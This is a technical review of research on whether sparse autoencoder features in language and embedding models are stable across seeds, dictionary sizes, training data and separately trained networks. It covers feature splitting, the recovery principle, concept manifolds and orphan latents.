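By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 SAE were novel compared with an SAE half the size. One fires on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE lowered its error by almost 10 percent. The researchers went from 768 latents to 12,288 in steps, by adding novel latents and then swapping the others. Both kinds of step reduced the error on average.

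The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete. This is compatible with a fixed list of features, since a small dictionary has no room for all of them. But some latents in the larger SAE resembled several latents in the smaller one, as if the larger SAE had combined them, which is harder to reconcile with a fixed list.

Leask and colleagues use an example of coloured shapes to explain why this could happen. Representing three colours and three shapes separately takes six latents, two of which must fire for a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents can give each combination its own latent, so only one has to fire. The sparsity penalty favours the nine-latent dictionary even if the network stores colour and shape separately.

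To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

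This is good evidence that large dictionaries contain related directions, but weaker evidence that the network builds its representation of Einstein from these parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variation in the directions. Related concepts may also have similar directions because they should have similar effects on the network's output, as Bricken and colleagues suggest. A network with a separate variable for Einstein could therefore still place it near "scientist".

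Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size yields a unique, complete and atomic set of units, and advise researchers to choose the size that suits their task. Their GPT-2 SAEs ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents, but all had 35 to 44 active latents per token. Peng and colleagues later argued that limiting active latents too tightly can itself cause splitting.

### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues assume that activations are exact sparse sums of atomic features, which Theorem 1 in their paper shows to be unique under strong conditions. Their recovery principle concerns dictionaries that are too small to hold all of these features. It states that a small SAE learns the most common features, and that a larger SAE keeps those and adds rarer ones. An SAE with m latents is guaranteed to recover feature i if

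pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

Here pᵢ is the fraction of inputs on which feature i is active, and T(m) is the sum of these fractions for all features beyond the m most common. C is a constant that does not depend on m.

Suppose each input contains exactly one feature, and the features appear on 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of the inputs, and so on. With four latents, T is 1/16. If C were 4, the principle would guarantee the two most common features, those with a frequency of at least 1/4. With six latents, T falls to 1/64 and the guarantee covers the four most common.

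A dictionary that contains exactly the m most common features fails only on inputs with a rarer feature, so its error is at most roughly proportional to T(m). A nearly optimal SAE cannot have much higher error, so it cannot represent a feature badly if that feature is far more common than all the features outside the top m combined.

The guarantee covers few features. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, an SAE needs four times as many latents to double the number of guaranteed features. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees. The theorem also requires a suitable k, a nearly optimal solution, and data in which no feature always accompanies another. A separate theorem covers hierarchical features, such as music and jazz, but guarantees only that the SAE recovers when each feature fires, not its exact direction.

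Peng and colleagues derive three predictions:

- Many latents in a small SAE should have matches in every larger SAE trained on the same data.
- SAEs trained on different data should share the features that are common in both.
- A large enough SAE should recover both broad features and the narrower ones beneath them.

They tested the predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. For each model they trained nine TopK SAEs, with 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 90 million embeddings. They set k to 32 for the four smallest, 64 for the next three and 128 for the two largest.

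To test the first prediction, the researchers compared each SAE with every larger one. They paired as many latents as possible, using each latent at most once and requiring a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They called a latent persistent if it had a partner in every larger SAE. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6 percent of latents were persistent for Gemini and 69.4 percent for Nemotron. When the researchers matched latents by the correlation of their activations instead, the figures were 59.7 percent for Gemini and 66.4 percent for Nemotron.

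They also trained extra SAEs to check the effects of the seed and of k. These are the results for Gemini:

| Latents | Matched in a new seed at the same size | Persistent in all larger SAEs | Persistent if the smaller SAE has k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 39.3% |

The figure of about 70 percent comes from the most favourable of these three sizes. The comparison with a new seed is more informative. In the SAE with 32,768 latents, 54.5 percent of latents had a match when only the seed changed, and 48.5 percent had a match in both larger SAEs. Changing the size therefore reduced matching only slightly more than changing the seed did. Size made more difference for the SAE with 512 latents, but those latents needed a match in eight larger SAEs rather than two.

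As the theory predicts, common latents persisted more often. At the three sizes from 16,384 to 65,536, frequency distinguished persistent latents from the others with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92. Lim and colleagues found that frequency predicted stability across seeds much less well, but they excluded very rare latents, whereas Peng and colleagues included them and counted only relatively strong activations.

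### Can a broad feature come back?

Persistence does not contradict the stitching results, because a growing dictionary can keep its common features and still add novel ones. Peng and colleagues ask whether a small SAE's latents appear in larger ones, while Leask and colleagues ask whether a large SAE's latents appear in smaller ones. The disagreement is over whether larger dictionaries contain more and more combinations, or whether the combinations eventually split into their parts.

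Peng and colleagues use "molecule" for a latent that mixes several atomic features. Their example is a family of three features for pets, dogs and cats. If the SAE has one latent for these features, the best option is a mixture that fires for any pet. With two latents, the best option is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent covers all pets. With three, the SAE can represent each feature separately, and the broad pet latent returns. On this account, splitting would appear as an SAE gets larger, then disappear once it has enough latents.

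The words beginning with "a" followed this pattern. With 512 latents, one latent fired on at least 88 percent of the words in each of the four groups. With 2,048, coverage fell below 40 percent in three groups, and with 131,072 it was back above 93 percent in all four. But the dip disappeared when the researchers gave the smaller SAEs the same limit on active latents (k) as the largest ones, so this limit may cause most of the splitting, rather than dictionary size. This fits the coloured shapes, where a combined latent is useful because it lets one latent fire instead of two.

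A broader test used three hierarchies of labelled categories: word prefixes, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological groups of species. For each category, the researchers looked for the single latent with the best F1 score, which combines the share of the category's examples on which the latent fires with the share of its firings that are correct. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. These were the two largest SAEs compared, and they also had the highest k.

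It is less certain that the largest SAE has reached atomic features. Peng and colleagues treat its latents as atoms when they break smaller SAEs' latents into parts, so this method cannot show whether any of its own latents are molecules. They do have some independent evidence that the larger SAE's latents are closer to atomic. Among the latents for the letter "a" and for two-letter prefixes beginning with it, the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 with 32,768 latents to 0.008 with 131,072. A shared "a" component would have kept these directions similar. Training a meta-SAE on the largest dictionary would test more directly whether its latents are atomic.

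The two studies also used different kinds of activations. An embedding summarises a whole text, whereas the GPT-2 SAEs worked on the residual stream, one token at a time. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next. Until someone repeats their experiment there, the combinations in GPT-2 remain unexplained, though too few active latents is a plausible cause.

### New training data

Kissane and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning about training data in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. They trained two ReLU SAEs on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. One used the Pile, a large general text collection, and the other used conversations with chatbots. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents, and the researchers trained each on 400 million tokens. They then tested how well each SAE could reconstruct the model's refusal direction, the average difference between its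 activations on harmful and harmless requests.

A single latent from the chat SAE rebuilt this direction at least as well as 32 latents from the Pile SAE. This is probably because harmful requests are rare in the Pile, so a latent for them would do little to reduce the error. The SAE's training data also mattered more than the network's chat training. An SAE trained on the base model with chat data rebuilt the direction better than one trained on the chat model with Pile data. However, the researchers trained only one SAE for each combination of data and network, so they could not compare the effect of the data with that of the seed.

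To test their second prediction, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents and k = 64 on five collections of text. Between 26 and 59 percent of latents had a match in an SAE trained on another collection. In the seed experiment with Gemini, 87 percent matched at 4,096 latents and 54.5 percent at 32,768, so a new seed at 16,384 latents would probably give a figure in between. The comparison is rough, but most changes of data seem to leave fewer matches than a change of seed alone. The lowest share, 26 percent, is probably less than half of what a new seed would give.

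The upper end of the range may be inflated because some of the collections overlap, and one contains all the others. Only two pairs share no datasets. One pair separates the Wikipedia-based datasets from the rest, and the other splits the datasets at random.

As a baseline, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them. Across collections, at most 15 percent of these directions matched, and the median was 1 percent. SAEs did much better, but this baseline is easy to beat because a small change in the data can rotate two principal components when the data vary almost equally along them. The link between frequency and matching is stronger support for the theory than this comparison. Latents that were common in both collections were much more likely to match, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93.

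The choice of text also affects how well two seeds agree. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same text with different seeds, and counted one-to-one matches with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On Pythia 2.8B, the two SAEs shared 29 percent of latents when the network itself generated the training text, 22 percent on each of two instruction datasets, and 13 percent on a third, FLAN. On Pythia 1.4B, they shared about 71 percent on each of the first three texts and 61 percent on FLAN.

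Cho and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to text unlike anything the network has learned to handle. Ordinary web text worked slightly better than text the network had generated, which they had expected to work best. In all five other language models, SAEs trained on the Pile agreed more than those trained on the model's generated text, and SAEs trained on the web collection FineWeb did so in four. The gaps were at most about 4 percentage points, and each figure comes from one pair of seeds.

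The study therefore gives no reason to prefer self-generated text, but suggests that an unsuitable dataset can lower agreement. The instruction data's lack of variety could be responsible, as well as its unfamiliarity. Most of the SAEs were trained on only 100 million tokens, and agreement between seeds rises slowly, so the absolute percentages may be low partly because training was short.

### Separately trained networks

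Two networks do not share a coordinate system, so researchers run both on the same text and compare when their latents fire. Bricken and colleagues used this method to obtain the median correlation of 0.72 between features of two one-layer transformers. They let several latents share the same best match, so the figure does not show that the two dictionaries correspond one to one.

Latents that fire together can still seem to affect the output differently. The two transformers' latents for Arabic script had an activation correlation of 0.91, but their weights for raising or lowering each possible next token had a correlation of only 0.23. Both latents made Arabic tokens more likely, and their weights differed mostly on tokens that neither affected much. When the researchers weighted these effects by the tokens that actually came next, latents that fired together usually helped predict the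 same tokens.

Features may also match between networks trained on the same text because of the text itself rather than anything the networks learned. To check this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their trained transformer and fitted an SAE to its activations. Many of the resulting latents fired on single tokens, such as "span" or "nature". Others fired on parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, but the researchers could not interpret them. Matching single-token latents are therefore weak evidence of shared learning. A match between latents for something more abstract, such as base64 strings that encode ordinary text, is stronger evidence.

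Larger networks that differ in more than their seed share fewer individual features. When Peng and colleagues compared their largest Gemini and Nemotron SAEs, about 11,000 of 131,072 latents (8 percent) matched with an activation correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (21 percent) matched at a cutoff of 0.5. Some of the shared features are very specific, such as those for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and species of milkvetch. SAEs of this size may also disagree a great deal across seeds, so the low percentages do not show that the two models represent mostly different things.

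Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether features have a similar arrangement in different language models, even if the features are not identical. They paired each latent with the latent in the other model whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. Then they discarded pairs that fired mainly on punctuation or blank space, pairs with no top token in common, and cases where several latents had the same partner. This usually left about 20 percent of the pairs.

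They compared the decoder directions of the remaining latents in two ways. SVCCA (singular value canonical correlation analysis) finds the linear transformations that maximize the correlation between the two sets of directions. RSA (representational similarity analysis) measures the distances between latents within each model and tests whether their rank order is similar in both. For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, SVCCA gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. RSA gave only 0.195, compared with almost zero for random pairings. The two models' features are therefore arranged in related ways, but the distances between features agree only weakly.

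Such scores cannot replace a count of matching features. The closest match for one model's rage latent might be a latent for angry dialogue in another model. If the closest matches for fear and joy differed in similar ways, the emotions could be arranged the same way in both models without any exact matches. Conversely, Lan and colleagues found sets of feature pairs with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA score of only about 0.03.

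The filtering also limits what the scores can show. Lan and colleagues report that removing the punctuation and blank-space pairs raised the similarity significantly, and the final scores don't cover the latents they removed. When they compared Llama 3 8B Instruct with Llama 3.1 8B, they kept only 7 percent of the pairs and still obtained an SVCCA score of just 0.3.

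## Could several dictionaries fit the model equally well?

If the activations leave a free choice between dictionaries, low agreement between seeds reflects the representation and not a fault in training. This explanation combines three claims:

- The runs share a space. Their unmatched latents differ individually but together span the same region of activation space.
- The basis within that space (the set of directions used to describe points in it) is arbitrary. Many bases reconstruct the activations equally well, and the seed determines which one an SAE learns.
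- The network itself has no preferred basis. Its later layers treat all directions in the space alike.

Even if several dictionaries span the same space, there may be only one correct set of directions in it. If SAE training doesn't favor any one set, the network may still use specific directions that the SAE fails to find.

### A concept that fills a circle

In the standard example, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) describes how a language model's activations for the seven days of the week lie around a circle within a plane. Suppose activations filled such a circle evenly. One SAE could cover it with twelve directions spaced 30 degrees apart, starting at 0 degrees, while another could use the same spacing but start at 15 degrees. Rotating the circle by 15 degrees leaves it unchanged, so both SAEs have the same average error.

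Rotating an SAE's directions would normally change the error, but *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that the directions of latents that fire together can be rotated within their group with little change in error. This freedom comes from the data rather than the SAE's design.

With m evenly spaced directions, the two dictionaries differ most when one is turned half a step from the other, or 180/m degrees. The table shows the best cosine between the original and turned directions, and the share of the variation that an SAE misses if only one latent can fire at a time. This share is the same at every rotation.

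| Directions | Half a step | Best cosine after the turn | Error with one active latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60° | 0.50 | 29% |
| 4 | 45° | 0.71 | 18% |
| 7 | 25.7° | 0.90 | 6% |
| 12 | 15° | 0.97 | 2% |

If two latents can fire at once, the error is zero in every row, because two neighbouring directions can together produce any point between them.

With three directions, no latent has a counterpart in the other run with a cosine similarity above the usual cutoff of 0.7. With twelve, every latent has one at 0.97, even though the two runs have no direction in common. The matched latents also behave differently. If only one latent fires at a time, each covers an arc of 30 degrees and shares half of it with the nearest counterpart on either side. For a concept that few inputs contain, a latent's activations would correlate at about 0.5 with those of each of these two counterparts. A dense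 tiling can therefore make two runs look far more alike than they are.

Some SAEs are trained with an L1 penalty, which encourages them to tile densely. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that this penalty favours having more directions than a basis needs. For example, a point at distance 1 from the centre, halfway between two perpendicular directions, needs an activation of about 0.71 on each, for a total penalty of about 1.41. A single latent pointing straight at it needs an activation of 1, for a penalty of only 1.

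Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs on points around a circle and found that the loss kept falling as the number of latents grew into the dozens. But when they let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, as it would if the concept varied in strength, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. For a circle, that is four latents, probably one for each direction along two perpendicular axes.

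Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of dense tiling in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Few latents had a very close neighbour in the same SAE. In some SAEs, 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one SAE they examined more closely, those neighbours were dead. Very close neighbours were more common in SAEs for Inception v1, though these could be duplicates.

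If SAEs do learn a circle as four latents along two axes, the circle cannot produce orphan latents. Each direction stays within 45 degrees of one in the other run however far the axes turn, which is close enough to pass the cutoff. Even three evenly spaced directions would have counterparts at 76 percent of rotations.

Rotation causes more disagreement in larger spaces. Suppose each of two runs has a pair of opposite latents along each of d perpendicular axes, and one run's axes are randomly rotated relative to the other's. The chance that a latent in one run has a counterpart in the other is then about 90 percent in three dimensions, 16 percent in ten and 4 percent in fifteen. The circle example alone therefore cannot explain latents that reappear in fewer than 5 percent of runs. Explaining them would require larger subspaces, or latents that mix the concept with something else.

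### Do unstable latents share a space?

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tested both how large a space the unstable latents span and whether it recurs. For each of the 96 GPT-2 runs, the researchers put the decoder directions of the unstable latents into a matrix and computed its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on. These measure how strongly the directions extend along each of a set of perpendicular axes. The effective rank summarises them in one number:

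ER = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ), where pₖ = σₖ / Σσⱼ

The effective rank is r if the directions spread evenly over r dimensions, and lower if they concentrate along a few axes. The researchers compared sets of equal size, since a larger set can span more dimensions, and divided each effective rank by 768, the dimension of the activations.

| Latents that reappear in | Effective rank / 768 |
|---|---|
| At most 1% of runs | 0.587 |
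| At most 5% of runs | 0.649 |
| At least 95% of runs | 0.808 |
| At least 99% of runs | 0.804 |

The unstable latents span a smaller space, but their effective rank of 0.59 to 0.65 means it still has about 450 to 500 dimensions. This space could contain many smaller subspaces that could each rotate independently, but we can't tell from the effective rank whether it does.

To see whether the space recurs, the researchers took the r strongest axes of the unstable latents in one run, a, and projected the unstable latents of another run, s, onto them. They then measured how much of the squared length remained:

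EV = ‖PₐXₛ‖² / ‖Xₛ‖²

Here Xₛ holds the directions from run s, and Pₐ is the projection onto the axes from run a. The axes from one run approximated the unstable latents of other runs well. However, projecting onto r random axes in this 768-dimensional space would also preserve r/768 of the squared length on average, which is half when r is 384. A high score therefore means more when r is small.

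A second test gives stronger evidence. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish unstable latents from all others by their decoder directions alone, then applied it to a different run. It performed almost as well on the new run as on the original. Its F1 score was about 0.73 for latents that never reappeared and 0.67 for those that reappeared in at most 10 percent of runs. By comparison, if a tenth of the latents were unstable, labelling every latent as unstable would score only 0.18. Unstable latents therefore lie in a different region from the other latents, and that region recurs across seeds.

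The runs could share a region even if no concept spans it. The paper suggests that the region may reflect known low-dimensional structure in transformers, such as attention outputs that vary along relatively few directions. Latents that fit only leftover reconstruction error could also gather in the same region in every run. In either case, the shared region would not show that the directions in it are interchangeable.

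Researchers do not always find a shared subspace across runs. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares three seeds on Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. It groups latents and scores the similarity of the groups' subspaces across runs, based on the angles between them. Identical subspaces score 1, and random d-dimensional ones score about d/384. Control tests confirmed that the score can detect a shared subspace, but latents for protein motifs scored low. The researchers tried only one group size and one correlation threshold, so a different grouping might reveal a shared subspace.

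### A plane in synthetic data

To test whether a free choice of basis can cause instability, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* uses synthetic data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Of these, 80 point in generic directions and the other 20 lie in a single plane. The dictionary has the form

W = [D; UV]

where D contains the 80 generic directions, the two rows of V span the plane, and the 20 rows of U give each remaining feature's position in it. Each activation is the sum of eight randomly chosen features, all with strength 1. Uniqueness theorems that rely on the spark condition do not apply here, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent.

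The researchers trained TopK SAEs on these data from several seeds. The generic features reappeared in nearly every run and closely matched the true directions. The features in the plane reappeared only about 25 percent of the time and matched the true ones poorly, though the space their latents spanned was still more similar across seeds than chance would predict. The two groups of features differed in the same way for other subspace sizes and values of k.

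The researchers conclude that features confined to a small shared subspace are enough to produce unstable latents, but they note that this does not prove every unstable latent in a real language model arises this way.

Rotation within the plane probably isn't the whole explanation even here, because it should have produced more matches. If each SAE had placed 20 latents at random angles in the plane, more than 99 percent of them would have had a counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.7. A reappearance rate of 25 percent is what one would expect if the other run had only one direction there. Many of the latents must therefore have pointed partly or wholly out of the plane. Four latents are enough to represent every point in a plane, so some of the others may have been surplus.

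The true directions in the plane were not interchangeable either, and the researchers found a way to recover some of them. They selected activations for which exactly one unstable latent fired. From each activation h they subtracted the SAE's reconstruction ĥ, then added back the unstable latent's contribution ĝ:

h − ĥ + ĝ ≈ g

If the SAE has represented the generic features correctly, the remaining vector is close to g, the true feature in the plane. The researchers grouped these vectors into 20 clusters and replaced the unstable directions with the cluster centres, which brought the dictionary much closer to the true one.

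This method is impractical because it requires knowing how many features the plane contains. Freezing the new directions and retraining the encoder also did not improve reconstruction. But the method shows that the data contained information about the right directions that the SAEs had not used. The process that generated the data had a definite basis, even though the choice of basis was arbitrary for the SAE.

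### Concept manifolds in a language model

Many concepts in real networks may be curves or surfaces instead of single directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call these shapes manifolds and describe three ways in which an SAE can represent one:

- In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the manifold's subspace and represents every point on it.
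- In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the manifold, and the latents rarely fire together.
- In dilution, many latents cover overlapping stretches, with several firing at each point.

An SAE with low enough error provably captures a manifold if its dictionary contains directions that span the right subspace and no two of its directions are too similar. The proof uses an idealised encoder and guarantees only the subspace, not a particular basis within it.

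They first tested these ideas on synthetic data made from eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres and helices, with six versions of each. Each 128-dimensional activation combined four of these 48 manifolds. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, using values of k from 3 to 25. To measure how well an SAE captured a manifold, they kept only the few latents whose directions best explained the manifold's variation and checked how much of it the SAE could still reconstruct. Capture was best near k = 4 and worse at lower and higher values. At high k, the SAEs spread the manifolds across many redundant latents. This might help explain why raising k made runs agree less on GPT-2 and Pythia, but this experiment did not compare seeds.

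The researchers then trained 25 SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and analysed those that explained more than 85 percent of the variation. They varied one concept at a time in a set of prompts, using 150 temperatures or 199 years, for example. The chosen latents explained more of a manifold's variation as the researchers allowed more of them. This share levelled off only when the latents far outnumbered the dimensions of the manifold's subspace, so these SAEs had diluted the manifolds instead of capturing them. For years, some latents fired on a particular final digit, while others responded to the decade.

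Bhalla and colleagues argue that manifolds can explain why features differ between runs, since several bases or tilings can represent the same shape. They did not test this by changing the seed. Their closest evidence comes from comparing SAEs of different designs and sizes. The SAEs' decoder directions were only weakly aligned, and their activations on random text were only slightly more consistent, but their activations on inputs from a single manifold aligned strongly.

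This is good evidence that the SAEs preserve the same geometry, but weak evidence that their bases are equally valid. As the researchers point out, any SAE that reconstructs the activations well must preserve their geometry. Two SAEs could therefore preserve the same manifold geometry even if only one had found the network's own directions. A better test would be to train several seeds of one design and check whether the latents that represent known manifolds are less stable than the rest.

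### Why do crowded latents recur more?

Lim and colleagues found that latents in Pythia 70M were more stable across runs where many of them crowded together, the opposite of what one might expect if runs chose freely among bases. Crowding alone predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.816. The next best predictors were a latent's contribution to reconstruction (0.802) and its average activation strength (0.780). In a separate experiment with shorter training, crowding's AUROC rose from 0.812 to 0.857 when the researchers used five seeds instead of three. On GPT-2 it was lower, at 0.698, but crowding was still the best single predictor.

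Crowding and stability both depend on cosines between decoder directions, so the link between them could be a by-product of how tightly a dictionary's latents are packed. To test this, the researchers applied a random rotation to the other run's whole dictionary. This preserves all the angles within that dictionary, including its crowded regions, but destroys any correspondence with the first run. After the rotation, no latent had a match at the 0.7 threshold, so the researchers labelled the closest matches as stable, keeping the proportion of stable latents the same as in the real data. Crowding predicted these labels no better than chance (AUROC 0.501), so dense packing alone does not explain the link.

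The rotation also moves the crowded regions away from each other, so this control cannot show whether a crowded latent has matched the wrong neighbour within the right region, but correlations between activations can. The median correlation was 0.90 for a stable latent's best match and at most 0.03 for its second-best. In the circle with twelve directions, a turn of half a step would make both correlations about 0.5. Agreement was also higher in the most crowded tenth of latents (0.95) than in the most isolated tenth (0.87). When the researchers required a correlation of at least 0.5 with the match in both other runs, the full classifier's AUROC hardly changed.

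These checks rule out dense tiling as the usual reason crowded latents pass the cutoff. But the activation check covers only stable latents, so it cannot show why unstable ones do not reappear in other runs, which a free choice of basis should explain.

Crowding is also a poor sign that latents share a subspace. Latents along perpendicular axes of a fifteen-dimensional space would not be crowded, yet a random rotation would leave almost all of them without a counterpart. Similarly, Bhalla and colleagues found that decoder cosines in Llama failed to identify which latents represented the same manifold, while statistics on which latents fire together did much better.

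The crowding result therefore counts against rotation in crowded regions, but rotation remains possible in larger, sparser ones. The result fits equally well with Lim and colleagues' simpler suggestion that isolated latents are accidents of initialisation. To distinguish between these explanations, one could replace all the unstable latents in one run with those from another and retrain only the encoder. If the basis is arbitrary, reconstruction should be about as good as before. None of these studies tried this.

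### Does the network have preferred directions?

Comparing SAEs cannot show whether the network itself favours some directions over others. Testing that requires changing the activations and observing what the network does. Li intervened on matched latents in this way, but tested whether two latents have the same effect, not whether a space contains preferred directions.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) experimented on the weekday circle in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, and report mainly on Llama. They averaged the activations for each day and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. Then they moved a weekday token's activation along this curve at layer 2 and measured the effect on later layers and on the output.

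Equal steps around the circle changed the output little near each day and much more between days, so the network did not treat all points on the circle alike. The researchers also measured how strongly layer 28 responded to small changes at layer 2. The response was weakest at the seven days, and these weak regions extended inward and outward from the circle like spokes.

They also looked for anything that might occupy the gaps between days:

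- **Time of day.** Adding a clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.
- **Uncertainty.** When a prompt was undecided between two days, the activation moved towards the centre along one day's spoke instead of around the circle towards the other day.
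- **Ordinary text.** In web text, the activations for each day were widely scattered. Most of the scatter came from shifts that affected all seven days alike, and removing these shifts left seven distinct clusters.

Earlier evidence had suggested a continuous circle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* found that "very early" and "very late" move a day towards its neighbours, although it noted that the days cluster at seven corners with nothing between them. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that distances along the curve correspond closely to changes in the model's behaviour. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the small shifts, but found a smooth change in behaviour only when they intervened at a layer close to the output.

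Seven clusters would also remove much of the SAE's freedom. If seven latents each point at one day, a single active latent can reconstruct any day without error. If that dictionary is rotated by half a step, a single latent misses 19 percent of the squared length. Two latents could still reconstruct the day exactly, but less sparsely. The unrotated dictionary therefore suits the data better, even though the two have a cosine of 0.90 and would count as the same under the usual cutoff. In Llama, Bhalla and colleagues did find latents selective for individual days.

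The case against a continuous circle isn't conclusive. Part of the seven-fold pattern comes from the model's scores for the weekday names, though some of it remains without them. Low sensitivity also may not reliably mark the activations that a network normally uses. Finally, weekdays are discrete, so they may be a poor guide to concepts that vary continuously.

Colour and temperature are better candidates for a space without preferred directions. Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama's layer-19 activations gradually from one colour or temperature to the next, and the model's answers changed smoothly. But answers about weekdays also changed smoothly when the intervention was in a late layer. Nobody has repeated the early-layer test on colour, which could show whether particular hues correspond to preferred directions.

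## Do the unshared features matter?

An orphan latent may be noise, a real but trivial pattern, or a useful feature that the other run missed. Researchers can ignore orphans if they are noise, but if they are useful features, anyone who trains a single SAE misses part of what the network represents and cannot tell which part.

### Reading the orphans

Paulo and Belrose used a language model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, to score how easy latents are to explain. They gave the model 40 examples of text on which a latent fired, and it wrote a short explanation. The model then used that explanation to classify 200 sequences, 100 on which the latent fires and 100 on which it doesn't. The detection score is the share it classified correctly, so guessing would score 0.5. Across two Pythia SAEs the average was 0.72, and the middle half of the scores lay between 0.62 and 0.80.

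Latents that recurred in more runs had higher explanation scores on average, and most poorly matched latents had low or middling scores. But a significant fraction of the latents that appeared in only one run scored well. One of these fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865, or 173 correct answers out of 200. The latent matched to it in the other run, with a cosine similarity of only 0.10, fires on characters inside longer words, often in non-English text.

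Paulo and Belrose picked this example because its explanation scored well and its partner's scored badly, so it shows that readable orphans exist but not how common they are. Their two other examples also come from legal writing. One fires on definite articles and other common words in legal documents, the other on abbreviated names of places and institutions in citations. The first run may have learned more latents for legal text than the second.

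Readability is an imperfect guide to whether a latent matters. Heap et al. (2026) warn in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that a high score does not guarantee that the network uses the feature. A latent with a low score may still be useful. An earlier post from EleutherAI, where Paulo and Belrose work, found that the lowest-scoring latents were often the ones that fired most. Their low scores may reflect a weakness in the method of explaining them.

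An orphan could also be a shared feature in disguise, if the other run has a latent with the same meaning but a different direction. Song and colleagues tested this by generating explanations for the matched latents of two Pythia runs and asking a language model to rate how similar the two explanations were, from 1 to 10. They rated 20 pairs from each range of cosines:

| Decoder cosine | Matched pairs | Average similarity of explanations |
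|---|---|---|
| 0.065 to 0.113 | 34 | 1.71 |
| 0.113 to 0.195 | 311 | 2.19 |
| 0.195 to 0.336 | 975 | 3.27 |
| 0.336 to 0.580 | 1,423 | 4.12 |
| 0.580 to 1.000 | 13,640 | 8.28 |

Most poorly matched latents therefore differ in meaning from their partners, although pairs with cosines of 0.34 to 0.58 seem to have something in common. The top cosine range is too wide to show whether meanings start to agree near the usual cutoff of 0.7 or only well above it.

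The other run might instead spread the same information over several latents. EleutherAI suggested in a post that SAEs trained with different seeds absorb different words into their latents, which would leave many latents without a counterpart. Paulo and Belrose later argued that absorption is not the main cause, partly because longer training increases absorption but reduces the number of orphans. They found no absorption in their own SAEs, but those were trained on MLPs, and the available measure was designed for the residual stream.

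### What unstable latents respond to

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares the explanations of stable and unstable latents in GPT-2. Typical unstable latents fire on words that start with "Tor", or on words that start with "pie" or "piez". Typical stable ones fire on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose, or on words related to peace and calmness. The researchers counted certain words in the explanations, using only latents with a detection score above 0.7:

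| Word in the explanation | Latent reappears in under 5% of runs | 5 to 10% | 90 to 95% | 95% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 20.9% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 8.2% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 20.5% | 31.3% | 32.0% |

Other common themes among unstable latents were capital letters and punctuation. Explanations of stable and unstable latents differ clearly enough that GPT-5, given 100 labelled examples, correctly classified 88 of 100 new ones. It was not shown the latents' activations or told what the labels meant.

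The pattern is strongest in latents that almost never reappear. Those that reappear in 5 to 10 percent of runs are much closer to the stable group, although the study has only 220 of them. Surface patterns therefore do not account for all the latents that a second run is likely to miss.

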